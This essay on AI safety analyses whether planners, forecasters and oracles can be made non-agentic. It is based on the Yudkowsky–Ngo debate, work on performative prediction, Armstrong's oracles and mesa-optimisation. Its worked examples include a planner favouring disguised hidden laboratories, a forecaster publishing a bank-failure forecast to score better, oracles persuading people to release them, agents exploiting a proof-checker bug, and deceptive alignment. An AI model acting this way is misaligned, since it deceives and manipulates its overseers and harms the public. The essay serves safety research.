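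*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* questions whether anyone can measure this kind of wanting objectively. It argues that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. Two researchers who started with different lists of possible goals might describe the same machine differently. This makes it riskier to predict what a system will do in new situations from the goal that best describes its past behaviour, though it would not make a machine that outwitted its operators any safer.

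A system can also pursue a goal when one of its parts does not. The planner in the example only ranks plans, but a charity that asked it for a revised plan every Monday and always followed the top one would steer persistently around obstacles. In the behavioural sense, the charity and the planner together would want to complete the programme, even if everyone at the charity hoped to cancel it.

### Whether it could lack a model of itself

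To do research, a scientist has to notice a gap in the evidence, choose an experiment to fill it and judge whether a calculation is likely to be right. An AI scientist would therefore arguably need some representation of its own knowledge and abilities. A system with such a representation is closer to working out that it is a program and that someone could switch it off.

The argument skips a step, because a system can look for information without thinking about itself. *Embedded Agency (2019)* describes an idealised player called Alexei, who exists outside the game he is playing. Alexei may make a move to find out which of several possible games he is in, without ever considering how his own mind works. Similarly, suppose a predictor assigns a 99% probability to a compound dissolving and a 50% probability to it being toxic. An ordinary program can compare the two numbers and recommend a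 toxicity test without any concept of itself.

But unlike any real machine, Alexei can store in his mind every game he might be playing. A real system has limited memory, runs on hardware in the world it is studying and sometimes makes mistakes, so it can often do better by keeping track of its own limits. A self-model therefore isn't strictly necessary for research, but it becomes more useful as the system works for longer and with less help.

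Ngo thought that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little awareness that it was an AI or that someone was training it. He contrasted a person, who sees and hears through a body, with a system that receives a file of results from a particle collider. He thought a self-model would be hard to acquire without strong pressure from training.

Yudkowsky asked whether science requires a self-model, and separately whether training an AI to do science would bring it so close to having one that it could easily stumble across the rest. He worried about the second possibility because of how he thought human intelligence evolved. In his account, early humans gained by outwitting each other, which required them to predict other minds. They could then use the same ability to think about their own minds, which made their intelligence more general. He accepted that a system that only studied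 data it had played no part in producing might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments.

If his account is right, language models are more worrying than protein predictors, because their training involves a great deal of predicting people. Commercial chatbots already fall short of Ngo's ideal, since developers train them to describe themselves as AI systems. A system built only for chemistry would be less likely to develop a self-model.

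### Whether it could lack consequentialist reasoning

The first two premises imply that something has to compare plans by their effects. Ngo accepted this but distinguished an AI that reasons about consequences to find the best plan for an imaginary situation from an AI that chooses its words to bring something about in its actual situation. LawZero relies on much the same distinction between predicting effects and choosing an answer for its effects.

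Yudkowsky agreed that the difference was real and might make a system noticeably less dangerous, but he expected people to overestimate it. Someone could describe the actual world as the "imaginary" situation, and one more line of code could carry out the resulting plan. A plan that would harm or manipulate its operators in an imaginary situation might also do the same to the people who read it.

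*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* gives a more exact definition of a consequentialist goal. Once someone knows the future state of the world, learning which actions led to it tells them nothing more about whether the goal was achieved:

*P*(success | future state, actions) = *P*(success | future state)

"Cure this patient" roughly has this property, but "Cure this patient without lying to anyone" doesn't, because two treatments could leave the patient equally healthy even if only one involved a lie. A developer might hope to make a planner safe by adding enough rules like the one against lying, including a rule against interfering with people who want to stop the project.

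Ngo asked why an AI couldn't have a goal like obedience as easily as the goal of achieving an outcome. Yudkowsky replied that the world is complicated, so a rulebook that worked as well as a goal would need a vast number of rules to cover every situation the system might meet. Bureaucracies write rules because they don't trust their staff to pursue the goal honestly, and the rules make them less efficient. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research, commented that people often willingly accept this loss of efficiency because someone who follows rules is easier to trust.

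Tallinn's point is a good one, and many professions combine goals with rules. A surgeon tries to cure patients but won't operate without consent. But a very capable planner that searches well will also find plans that obey the wording of a rule and defeat its purpose. For example, a rule against interfering with shutdown might not cover signing a contract that makes shutdown ruinously expensive.

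### Useful before dangerous

Ngo granted that an arbitrarily powerful planner would be dangerous, but he argued that developers might build AI that greatly outperforms people at research before they build AI that is any good at taking over the world. He thus rejected the first premise in the form the argument needs, suggesting that many hard and valuable problems don't require a search general enough to include outwitting people.

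His main reason was that evolution optimised humans for survival and for competing with each other, and hardly at all for science. It should therefore be much easier to build a machine that matches Einstein at physics than one that matches a conqueror at seizing power. He also noted that people pass very little knowledge to their children through their genes. Each person has to relearn almost everything, a limit neural networks don't face, and he thought this made humans more goal-directed than they would otherwise be.

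Yudkowsky answered that evolution didn't optimise humans for building nuclear power stations either. Early humans benefited from making stone axes and scheming against rivals, and the general abilities they developed turned out to be enough for nuclear physics. Training on science could likewise produce abilities that work on politics.

In a comment on Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks. The easier ones included beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the harder ones included founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for every task, but it is plainly wrong about chess, since programs already beat grandmasters safely. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and wanted to know why curing cancer should count as dangerous too.

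The best answer in the comments was that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the outside world. Chess is easy for computers and doesn't involve the outside world, whereas founding a huge company is hard and involves many people. That seems right, but as Ngo pointed out, it leaves open at what point tasks become dangerous. Nobody in the discussion could explain why the danger wouldn't begin at tasks half as hard, or ten times as hard.

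Part of the disagreement was about what AI should be used for. Yudkowsky wanted to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. He thought this would take abilities well beyond any human's. Somebody who just wants better medicines can stop at a much lower level of ability. Yudkowsky agreed that existing systems outperformed people at many tasks without being able to attempt a takeover.

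Events since 2021 have cast doubt on some of what both Yudkowsky and Ngo expected. Yudkowsky suspected that enlarging models like GPT-3 would not alone lead to general AI, partly because they had no way to search harder, but developers can now let a model reason for longer before it answers. Ngo imagined a capable AI scientist that lost track of its work after a week or a month because nobody had trained it to work for longer. Yudkowsky doubted that such a limit would hold, citing a language model trained to handle about 380 tokens at once that then handled around 4,000. Coding agents have since completed large projects, such as the conversion of the Bun codebase. AI has become very useful without taking over, as Ngo hoped, but many of the most useful systems are agents. A later section examines what AI-made discoveries add to this evidence.

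### Keeping the search inside mathematics

A more cautious reply is to restrict a system to a subject that contains no people, without limiting how hard it searches there. This mainly denies the third premise. A program looking for a proof faces only mathematical obstacles, and no sequence of valid proof steps prevents a person from closing the program.

Yudkowsky said that if a single machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would immediately make finding it the main line of research, but he knew of no theorem whose proof would be enough. He thought a theorem-proving system might combine a very large memory for patterns in proofs with a separate search program like AlphaZero's, and might never need to understand mathematics as deeply as people do.

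The two of them together listed reasons why science is harder to confine. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. People also have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof.

They ended up discussing whether molecular-scale engineering differs fundamentally from predicting how proteins fold. If it doesn't, Yudkowsky said, developers could perhaps do it safely with a successor to AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe this, but he thought an engineering system that never learned about people was among the more plausible lucky outcomes.

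The system must actually be confined, though. The theorem-proving agents were working on pure mathematics, but they could affect their proof checker and exploited a bug in it. A program that could only output a list of logical steps, with a separate and reliable checker, would be much closer to what Ngo had in mind.

### Scoring plans on human approval

A developer could also have the planner rank plans both by whether they would work and by whether people would approve of them. If this succeeded, a plan that defied the planner's operators would count as a bad plan, so the search would no longer favor plans that get around people. This is also an objection to the third premise.

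Selecting plans that get good feedback can produce plans that are good at getting feedback, an objection Ngo anticipated. Suppose the charity's planner now multiplies each plan's chance of approval by its chance of success, again using invented approval figures. The honest plan scores 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. The plan with hidden laboratories, fully explained, scores 0.05 × 0.97, or about 0.05, so it is no longer a contender. But a third version, which describes the laboratories as routine backups, has a 95% chance of approval. It scores 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92, and comes first.

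The planner could instead estimate whether people would approve if they understood everything the plan would do. The disguised plan would then score as badly as the open one. This is an improvement, but the estimate has to be honest and the charity can't easily check that, so the proposal depends on something like LawZero's predictor.

Approval also has to pick out good plans from many bad ones. In the comments on Raemon's post, the researcher jsteinhardt argued that this is more feasible than it sounds. If 1% of plans are good, finding one takes about 7 bits of information, where each bit halves the possibilities. If one in ten billion is good, it takes only about 33 bits.

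Another commenter, habryka, objected that each answer could take a lot of human time. At ten hours per plan, one person would need about 100,000 years to judge a hundred million plans. Jsteinhardt replied that people can say which of two plans is better and developers can train a model to imitate those judgments, so people don't have to wait for a good plan to turn up. Researchers had already used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

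However, a subtly dangerous research programme may be harder to recognise than a backflip. Habryka also suspected that a planner would propose dangerous plans for a structural reason, and that training it to avoid them could therefore make it much worse at its job. In the charity's case, the loss is only seven percentage points, from 0.97 to 0.90. Most people would gladly accept that loss if they could tell which plans to reject.

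### Drexler on why AI need not want anything

Drexler has argued in more recent writing that AI systems need not want anything, however capable they become. People have a drive to survive because evolution favoured ancestors who had one. Developers select networks for how well they perform tasks, and a network can perform well without caring whether it is run again. Ngo similarly argued that human goals depend on emotions and rewards that evolution built in, and that an AI without them could be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns.

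This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence always comes with a desire for self-preservation. It doesn't fully answer the argument from planning, because the charity's planner had no desires either and still put the hidden laboratories first.

Drexler answers the argument better with his services model, in which he denies the fourth premise. If competing systems criticise each plan before people choose one, the people's choice matters a great deal. Criticising a plan would also be easier than making one, since a critic would only need to find one hidden laboratory.

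## Whether answering questions gives a reason to influence the world

The argument from planning doesn't obviously apply to a forecaster, because a forecaster doesn't draw up plans. But its forecasts can affect the events they predict. If it estimates the chance that a bank will fail, depositors may read the estimate and withdraw their money, making failure more likely. A system rewarded for accuracy could then score better by giving forecasts that make the world easier to predict.

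### How accuracy can favour a bank failure

A scoring rule assigns a score to a forecast once the outcome is known. One common rule is squared error. If a forecaster gives an event the probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. When the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if an honest report always does at least as well as any other, and strictly proper if an honest report always does better. The logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models is also strictly proper.

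The other term, *q*(1 − *q*), measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest for a coin toss and zero when the outcome is certain. This term is usually harmless because the forecaster can't change *q*.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 5%. If it is 30% or higher, they panic and the true probability is 99%.

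| Published forecast | True risk after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.0700 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.2500 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Both 5% and 99% are fixed points, meaning forecasts that are still correct after people have reacted to them, so a forecaster could honestly publish either. But 99% has the smaller error, because a bank in the middle of a panic is more predictable than a healthy one. A forecaster that aims only for accuracy therefore has a reason to publish the forecast that destroys the bank, even if it has no wish to harm the bank.

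Perdomo and colleagues named this general phenomenon in their 2020 paper "Performative Prediction". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that such a forecast can make itself either wrong or true. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a prediction machine, is a well-known treatment in AI safety. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* includes it in a collection of posts on the subject.

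Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would be more accurate in the world that results from making it. They call it performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each possible forecast is scored on the outcomes it would lead to. In the bank example, 5% and 99% are both stable, but only 99% is optimal.

Having only one fixed point doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where a false forecast scores better than the only self-consistent one. For example, a second bank, whose depositors react gradually, might have a true risk of 0.15 + *p*/2 when the forecast is *p*. The only fixed point is 30%, with an average squared error of 0.21. A forecast of 0% lowers the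 risk to 15% and has an error of 0.15. The false forecast happens to be good for this bank, but anyone who relied on it would be wrong about the real risk.

These errors need not be small. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, randomly choosing how the forecast affected the world each time. In the 948 simulations that finished, the best-scoring forecast was on average a distance of 0.10 from the truth. They calculated these forecasts directly instead of training a model, so the simulations show what the scoring rule rewards but not what a real system would learn.

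### How a system could learn to exploit this

Training on historical records, like a base model's pre-training, doesn't reward a model for steering events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways a model could come to steer them anyway. It might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. It might learn from historical data to aim for accuracy in general, then keep doing so once its forecasts affect the outcome. Developers might also use a different training method, or choose between finished systems by their results.

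Selection between systems is the most ordinary of these routes. Suppose a company runs ten forecasting systems for a year and keeps the one with the best record. If one of them happened to publish alarming forecasts that started bank runs, it could easily be the one the company keeps. LawZero's consequence invariance forbids this kind of selection, but choosing a system by its record is an obvious thing for a company to do.

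LessWrong's page summarises an argument by Yudkowsky that an oracle, besides making events more predictable, might give better answers by converting everything around it into computing hardware. That would require a system that pursues accuracy as a goal in the world, and the next section discusses whether training produces such systems. The remedies below are mostly meant to ensure that even a system that pursued a high score would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

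### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is an arbitrarily intelligent reward-maximiser that would escape if it could, and at least one possible message would persuade people to release it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, a program hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with no reward before they read the answer. So the oracle can't gain from a reader's reaction, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

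Suppose depositors stay calm when they see no forecast. The oracle then answers 5%, because an answer of 99% would score very badly in an erasure. The newspaper publishes 5%, and the forecast is correct.

A counterfactual oracle is also good at giving warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future dangers want predictions that will prove false, because they hope to prevent the dangers. If a warning led a regulator to rescue a bank, an oracle scored on published forecasts would lose points for the false prediction, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

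But an oracle with no incentive to cause harm can still cause it. Suppose a weaker bank has a 35% risk of failure when depositors see no forecast. The oracle honestly answers 35%, the newspaper prints it, and the resulting panic raises the risk to 99%, so the published forecast was also far too low.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the loss of accuracy in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the results of erasures. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 would earn 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts, but not when the public did. The network never received a reward for influencing profits, so the experiment didn't test whether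 the method would stop a manipulative system.

The method also makes training slow. If the program hides one answer in a hundred, developers need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. The scoring has to be automatic and impossible for the oracle to manipulate. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden. Developers also can't replace a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

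Events that depend on many answers are even harder to handle. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast every week, and whether the bank survives the year depends on all 52. To find out what would happen without any forecasts, the program would have to hide every one. If each forecast independently had a 1% chance of being hidden, the probability of hiding them all would be 0.01⁵², or 10⁻¹⁰⁴. The designers could instead hide a whole year's forecasts at once, but then the newspaper would get no forecasts from the oracle that year.

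*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the erasures happen only in the system's model of the world. The system works out which answer would be best if nobody read it, so the operators never have to hide a real one. This saves a lot of time, but the answer is only as good as the system's model of what would happen if it went unread, which nobody gets to observe.

### Allowing only a few answers

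Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged to be safe. Unlike a long essay, a "yes" or "no" probably couldn't contain a clever argument for releasing the oracle. The oracle would still be useful for some scientific questions. For example, a chemist could list 1,024 compounds and ask which to test first, and the answer would contain ten bits of information.

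The restriction doesn't protect the bank if the list contains both 5% and 99%. The oracle still gets a better score by choosing 99%, since a single number is enough to start a panic. The newspaper could remove every answer of 30% or higher, so that 5% would score best, but then the oracle could never warn anyone about a bank that really was about to fail.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. The bank question fails this test, because the best answer is 5% if the oracle stays silent and 99% if it answers. Choosing a compound usually passes, because telling a chemist to test a molecule doesn't change how well it binds. The method is safer for questions about nature than for forecasts of what people will do, but using it requires knowing in advance how people would react to the answer.

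An oracle that cares about its total reward over many questions could also give a series of answers that are each harmless but add up to a dangerous message. Using several oracles doesn't avoid this. If people think any five-bit message is safe, they might ask one oracle for the first half of a ten-bit answer and another for the second half. If they can't check the first half before asking for the second, the two oracles could each supply part of a message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before asking the next question, which is easy for a laboratory test that takes a day but not for a drug trial that takes ten years.

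### Changing the scoring rule

Developers could also change what the system is scored on. The simplest change that would save the bank is to add a penalty of 0.1 whenever it fails. The average penalty for forecasting 5% becomes 0.0475 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0525. For 99% it becomes 0.0099 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.1089, so the lower forecast now has the smaller penalty. The rule is still proper in the ordinary sense, because the extra penalty depends only on whether the bank fails, not on the forecast.

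However, the developers have given the forecaster a stake in whether the bank survives, and non-agentic AI was supposed to avoid having a stake in outcomes. They would also have to set a penalty for every other outcome its forecasts might affect, which is much the same problem as telling an AI everything that people value.

Oesterheld and colleagues looked for rules that reward only honesty. For forecasts with two possible outcomes, they proved that a suitable rule can keep the error as small as anyone likes, given a known limit on how sharply the world reacts to a small change in the forecast. But such rules are impractical. If the true probability can move by as much as the forecast does, and developers want an error of at most 0.01, their formula makes accuracy near 67% about 130,000 times as important as accuracy near 50%. A system trained this way might be very bad at forecasting events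 with a probability near 50%.

The first bank doesn't meet the condition, because its risk jumps from 5% to 99% at a single point. When there are several fixed points, even these special rules favour either the highest or the lowest. With three or more outcomes, such as failure, rescue and survival, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general.

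*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast by its estimated distance from the true probability. For squared error, where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the true probability, this means keeping (*p* − *q*)² and dropping *q*(1 − *q*), the term that rewards predictability. Accurate forecasts of 5% and 99% would then both score a perfect zero, so the system would gain nothing by causing a panic.

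This rule is hard to apply because nobody observes *q*. If two independent banks reacted in the same way to the same forecast, developers could record each outcome as 1 for failure and 0 for survival, then multiply (*p* − first outcome) by (*p* − second outcome). The average of this product is exactly (*p* − *q*)². But a single bank provides only one outcome, and two real banks are rarely independent in a panic. The rule also leaves a tie, so a system could still publish 99%, though it would no longer have a reason to prefer that forecast.

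Another option is to keep an ordinary scoring rule but treat the world's reaction as fixed during each round of training. Developers publish a forecast, see what happens, train the system to predict that result, and repeat. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this process reaches a fixed point without giving the system an incentive to choose between fixed points. In the bank example, if the system first forecasts 10%, the true risk is 5%, and the forecast settles at 5%. If it first forecasts 40%, the forecast causes a panic and later settles at 99%. The system ends up honest in both cases, but the bank's survival depends on where training happened to start.

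### Making predictors compete

With the methods so far, the newspaper asks for a single forecast of what will happen. It could instead ask what would happen under each choice it might make. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified epidemic to show why this helps. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the infections and a low one lets them happen, so no single forecast can be right. But it is correct to say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

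In the same way, the predictor could tell the newspaper's editor that the bank has a 5% risk of failing if the paper publishes a low forecast and a 99% risk if it publishes a high one. The editor would choose the low one. But the predictor has a reason to lie, because it gets a better score if the editor publishes the high forecast, which makes the outcome more predictable. It could say that the bank is certain to fail after a low forecast and has a 99% risk after a high one. The editor would then publish the high forecast and never discover the lie, because nobody would see what happens after a low one.

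Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two, each gets its own score minus its rival's. If both are honest, they both score zero whatever the editor does, so neither gains from a bank failure. Suppose instead that one claims the bank is certain to fail if the low forecast is published, while the other truthfully says the chance is 5%. The editor can act on the more favourable prediction and publish the low forecast. The liar's average error is then 0.95, compared with 0.0475 for the honest predictor, so on average the liar scores about -0.90 and the honest predictor about +0.90.

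Hudson proves that under this system every stable outcome leads the decision-maker to the option they actually prefer, and that no other scoring method does this without favouring particular outcomes. Hudson concludes that an incentive for honesty is very unlikely to arise by accident. Ordinary competition can still help in a different way. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a model in which having two companies offer identical services is enough to prevent either from profiting by steering its users.

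Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks. In each test, a simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose between eight actions after seeing the networks' predictions. Hudson designed the training to reward the networks for influencing that choice. Networks trained on ordinary accuracy learned to exploit this incentive. They became very accurate about the chosen action. But their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained with competitive scoring kept improving on both measures.

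In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision-maker. Training two slightly different versions of a network in competition with each other reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. The results are encouraging evidence that competitive training works, and clear evidence that a network can learn to manipulate when training rewards it. But Hudson built the incentive to manipulate into the training, and the networks were tiny, so the experiments don't show how often a large language model would find such a strategy by itself.

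The proof assumes that all the predictors have access to the true probabilities. A predictor that was better than its rival at forecasting how panics unfold could gain by causing one, because its advantage would be biggest there. Over many questions, it could also gain by steering people towards topics it predicted better. Two copies of one model would mostly avoid this problem because they would predict equally well, but they would also share their mistakes, like identical checkers in Drexler's scheme.

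The decision-maker must also describe the options in enough detail. Hudson describes a professor who asks which restaurant to visit without saying what they would order. A predictor could forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal, which might lead them to order something cheap and make the forecast come true. Hudson shows that people can search a very long list of options efficiently, but they still have to write the list. Because the system scores only the predictions for the chosen option, predictions for the others may be less reliable.

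### Treating the answer as an intervention

LawZero would leave the choice between fixed points to ordinary code outside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention, an action that changes the world from outside, and write do(*Q̃* = *q*) for publishing the forecast *q*. Before publishing anything about the bank, the scaffold sends the Predictor questions of the form "If the system published *q*, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The Predictor should output 5% for a published forecast of 20%, and 99% for one of 50%. It gets no reward for making any of these forecasts come true.

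The scaffold then looks for a forecast that would still be correct after publication:

*q* = *Q*(bank fails | do(*Q̃* = *q*))

The scaffold finds 5% and 99%, and chooses between them using a rule that people have written and can audit. A sensible rule would pick the safer one. LawZero's guardrail would also block the higher forecast if people had listed bank failure as a harm, because publishing 99% instead of staying silent would raise the log-odds of failure from −2.94 to 4.60. That increase of 7.54 is far above the threshold of 1 in the earlier example. The scaffold also handles the weaker bank better than the counterfactual oracle does, because it would detect that a forecast of 35% would stop being true once the newspaper printed it.

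The method works only if the Predictor can accurately judge what would happen after forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which forecasts affect events, and adding the results to the training data. But these situations might not teach a system much about how millions of depositors would behave in a crisis.

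Someone also has to choose the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest one that ignores the consequences, such as picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future". If that means the more uncertain forecast, the rule would save the first bank, because 5% is closer to 50% than 99% is. But if a panic raised the risk only to 60%, the fixed points would be 5% and 60%, and the same rule would pick 60%, which causes the panic. A rule that picks the safer forecast would avoid this, but people would have to agree on what counts as safe, which is a political decision when, for example, a forecast helps bank customers but hurts investors.

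Sometimes there is no fixed point. In the epidemic example, LawZero's scaffold could publish the forecast closest to being correct, but that forecast is 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points. It would be more useful to withhold it and tell officials what would happen with and without distancing.

The calculation also gets much harder when forecasts affect each other. A run on one bank makes people nervous about the others, so the scaffold can't check each forecast separately. If 20 banks each had two candidate forecasts, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, and the scaffold would need to find one in which every forecast stayed correct after people had read the whole set. When forecasts are published over several months, earlier answers also affect which questions people ask later. Even if the Predictor never tried to exploit this, the people who wrote the scaffold's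 rules would greatly influence what happened next.

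## Whether training can produce goals nobody specified

Careful scoring can remove a predictor's reward for steering the world, but the trained network might still have aims. Training selects networks only by their answers, so it doesn't separate a network with aims from one without if both answer equally well. LawZero argues that dangerous networks of this kind are very rare. Other researchers worry that training may favour networks with aims, because searching for good answers is an efficient way to find them.

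### Why training might produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory behind this worry. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for network settings that reduce the penalty. It usually finds a network that only applies learned rules, but it could find one that runs its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser, and many writers now call it an inner optimiser.

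The definition is about how a system works internally, regardless of what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching.

A simple model in the paper shows when training would favour an inner search. Suppose training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining candidates, and has to prepare the network for *N* situations that each need a completely different response. Building an inner search that supplies *x* bits in every situation costs *f*(*x*) bits. Each situation then gets

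(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose training has *P* bits of optimization to divide equally among *N* situations, and building a search that adds *x* bits in every situation uses *f*(*x*) of them. Each situation gets *P*/*N* bits without the search and (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x* with it, so the search is worth building when *N* is greater than *f*(*x*)/*x*. For example, let *P* be 1,000 and suppose building a 10-bit search uses 500. With 10 situations, learned rules alone supply 100 bits each, and adding the search lowers this to 60. With 1,000 situations, rules alone supply 1 bit each, and the search raises this to 10.5. The two methods break even at 50 situations.

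Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, one of which is that the situations have nothing in common. In practice, a rule a network learns for one disease often helps with another, so the network can do more without searching than the model implies.

Their other argument is that a search program can be shorter than the solution it finds. If a network is trained on a single maze with 10,000 left-or-right turns, storing the route takes 10,000 bits, while a program that can search any maze might be much shorter. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data, so training might find the search program even though it used only one maze.

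Some features of training make inner optimisers less likely. A limit on computing time favours stored rules, because searching is slow. Training also changes a network in small steps that mostly have to reduce the penalty, so it may never reach a search procedure that helps only once most of it is in place. Searching also helps less on narrow tasks. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that using many separate services could make inner optimisers less likely, which is a point in favour of Drexler's plan.

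Training a network to predict people makes it more likely to develop an inner optimiser. To predict how a person will get what they want, the network has to represent some of that person's search for a way to get it, and it might reuse the same computation to pursue goals of its own. This is a bigger concern for the Scientist AI, whose predictions would include human behaviour, than for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

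### From a search to a goal

The danger comes from an inner search whose objective concerns the outside world, and not every inner search has such an objective. A predictor might search for the illness that best explains a patient's symptoms, and that only requires comparing explanations. Hubinger and colleagues assume that searching gives a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether a search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

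If a network does have an objective, that objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a network to reach the door in a maze, where every door happens to be red. The network might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would behave identically either way until someone put it in a maze with a blue door. They also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes choose not to have children. They warn that this analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

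A predictor might learn either to report what the data support or to make its forecasts match outcomes. On historical records, where forecasts can't change anything, both objectives lead to the same answers. Once a newspaper publishes the forecasts, the network could serve the second objective by predicting that a bank will fail, if the prediction would start a run that makes it fail. So training without any reward for outcomes could still produce a network with goals about them, although this example doesn't show that this is likely.

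The worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a network gives the answers its developers want because doing so serves some other aim. The network would need to know something about its own training and have an aim that extends beyond the current question. Both requirements are demanding for a predictor, but a system could meet the first if it understood the world as well as LawZero hopes.

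### Agents inside the hypotheses

The researcher Paul Christiano arrived at a related worry by thinking about Solomonoff induction, an ideal mathematical method of prediction that no real computer can fully carry out. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and these starting weights are called the universal prior.

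Some short programs simulate whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules and can produce complicated patterns. A simulated universe might contain intelligent beings who want to influence other universes, including ones where somebody uses Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. These beings could run a simulation that reproduces that person's observations exactly until one of those decisions, then changes what happens next. The hypothesis that the data come from this simulation would predict everything correctly until then, so the data could not rule it out before the decision.

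How much the simulation hypothesis matters depends on its length. Suppose the true account of someone's observations takes 1,000 bits. A simulation hypothesis that takes 1,010 bits gets 1/1,024 as much weight as the true account, while one that takes 990 bits gets 1,024 times as much.

The simulation adds a second universe, but it doesn't necessarily need more bits than the true account. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, points out that the true account also has to specify where in the universe the observations come from. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it is running on a computer, so the true account needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a robot's sensors and not from the inside of a star. If the simulators simulate only decision-makers, the simulation account can leave out most of these bits.

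Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, which seems reasonable because the case for a malign prior assumes a lot. The beings' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have computing power to spare, and its inhabitants have to care about other universes. The hypothesis that they interfere also loses weight whenever an important decision passes without interference.

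Another objection, in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that beings inside a program could not calculate the universal prior, because no program can. A reply to the post says that the beings only need a more efficient method of prediction than the system that contains them, and that some solutions to a problem are usually much more efficient than others.

The discussion under Wyeth's post is more relevant to real systems. One commenter defends a version of the method that considers only programs below a certain length and running time. If a good predictor in that set takes *K* bits to write, the method's total prediction error exceeds that predictor's by at most about *K* bits. Another commenter replies that the bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. Giving a probability of one in a million to a disaster that then happens adds about 20 bits of error, so if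 *K* is 1,000, the bound would allow 50 such mistakes. A hypothesis with a goal could predict perfectly for years and make its mistakes when they mattered most. It could also give deliberately false predictions about options people were unlikely to choose, since nobody would ever score those predictions.

This argument matters for LawZero, which also aims for a posterior that favours short descriptions of the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If a hypothesis involving such an agent came to dominate, they say, people could find it by asking the system to explain its data. They add that a posterior that gave high probability to a malicious agent would also give high probability to that agent doing harm, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

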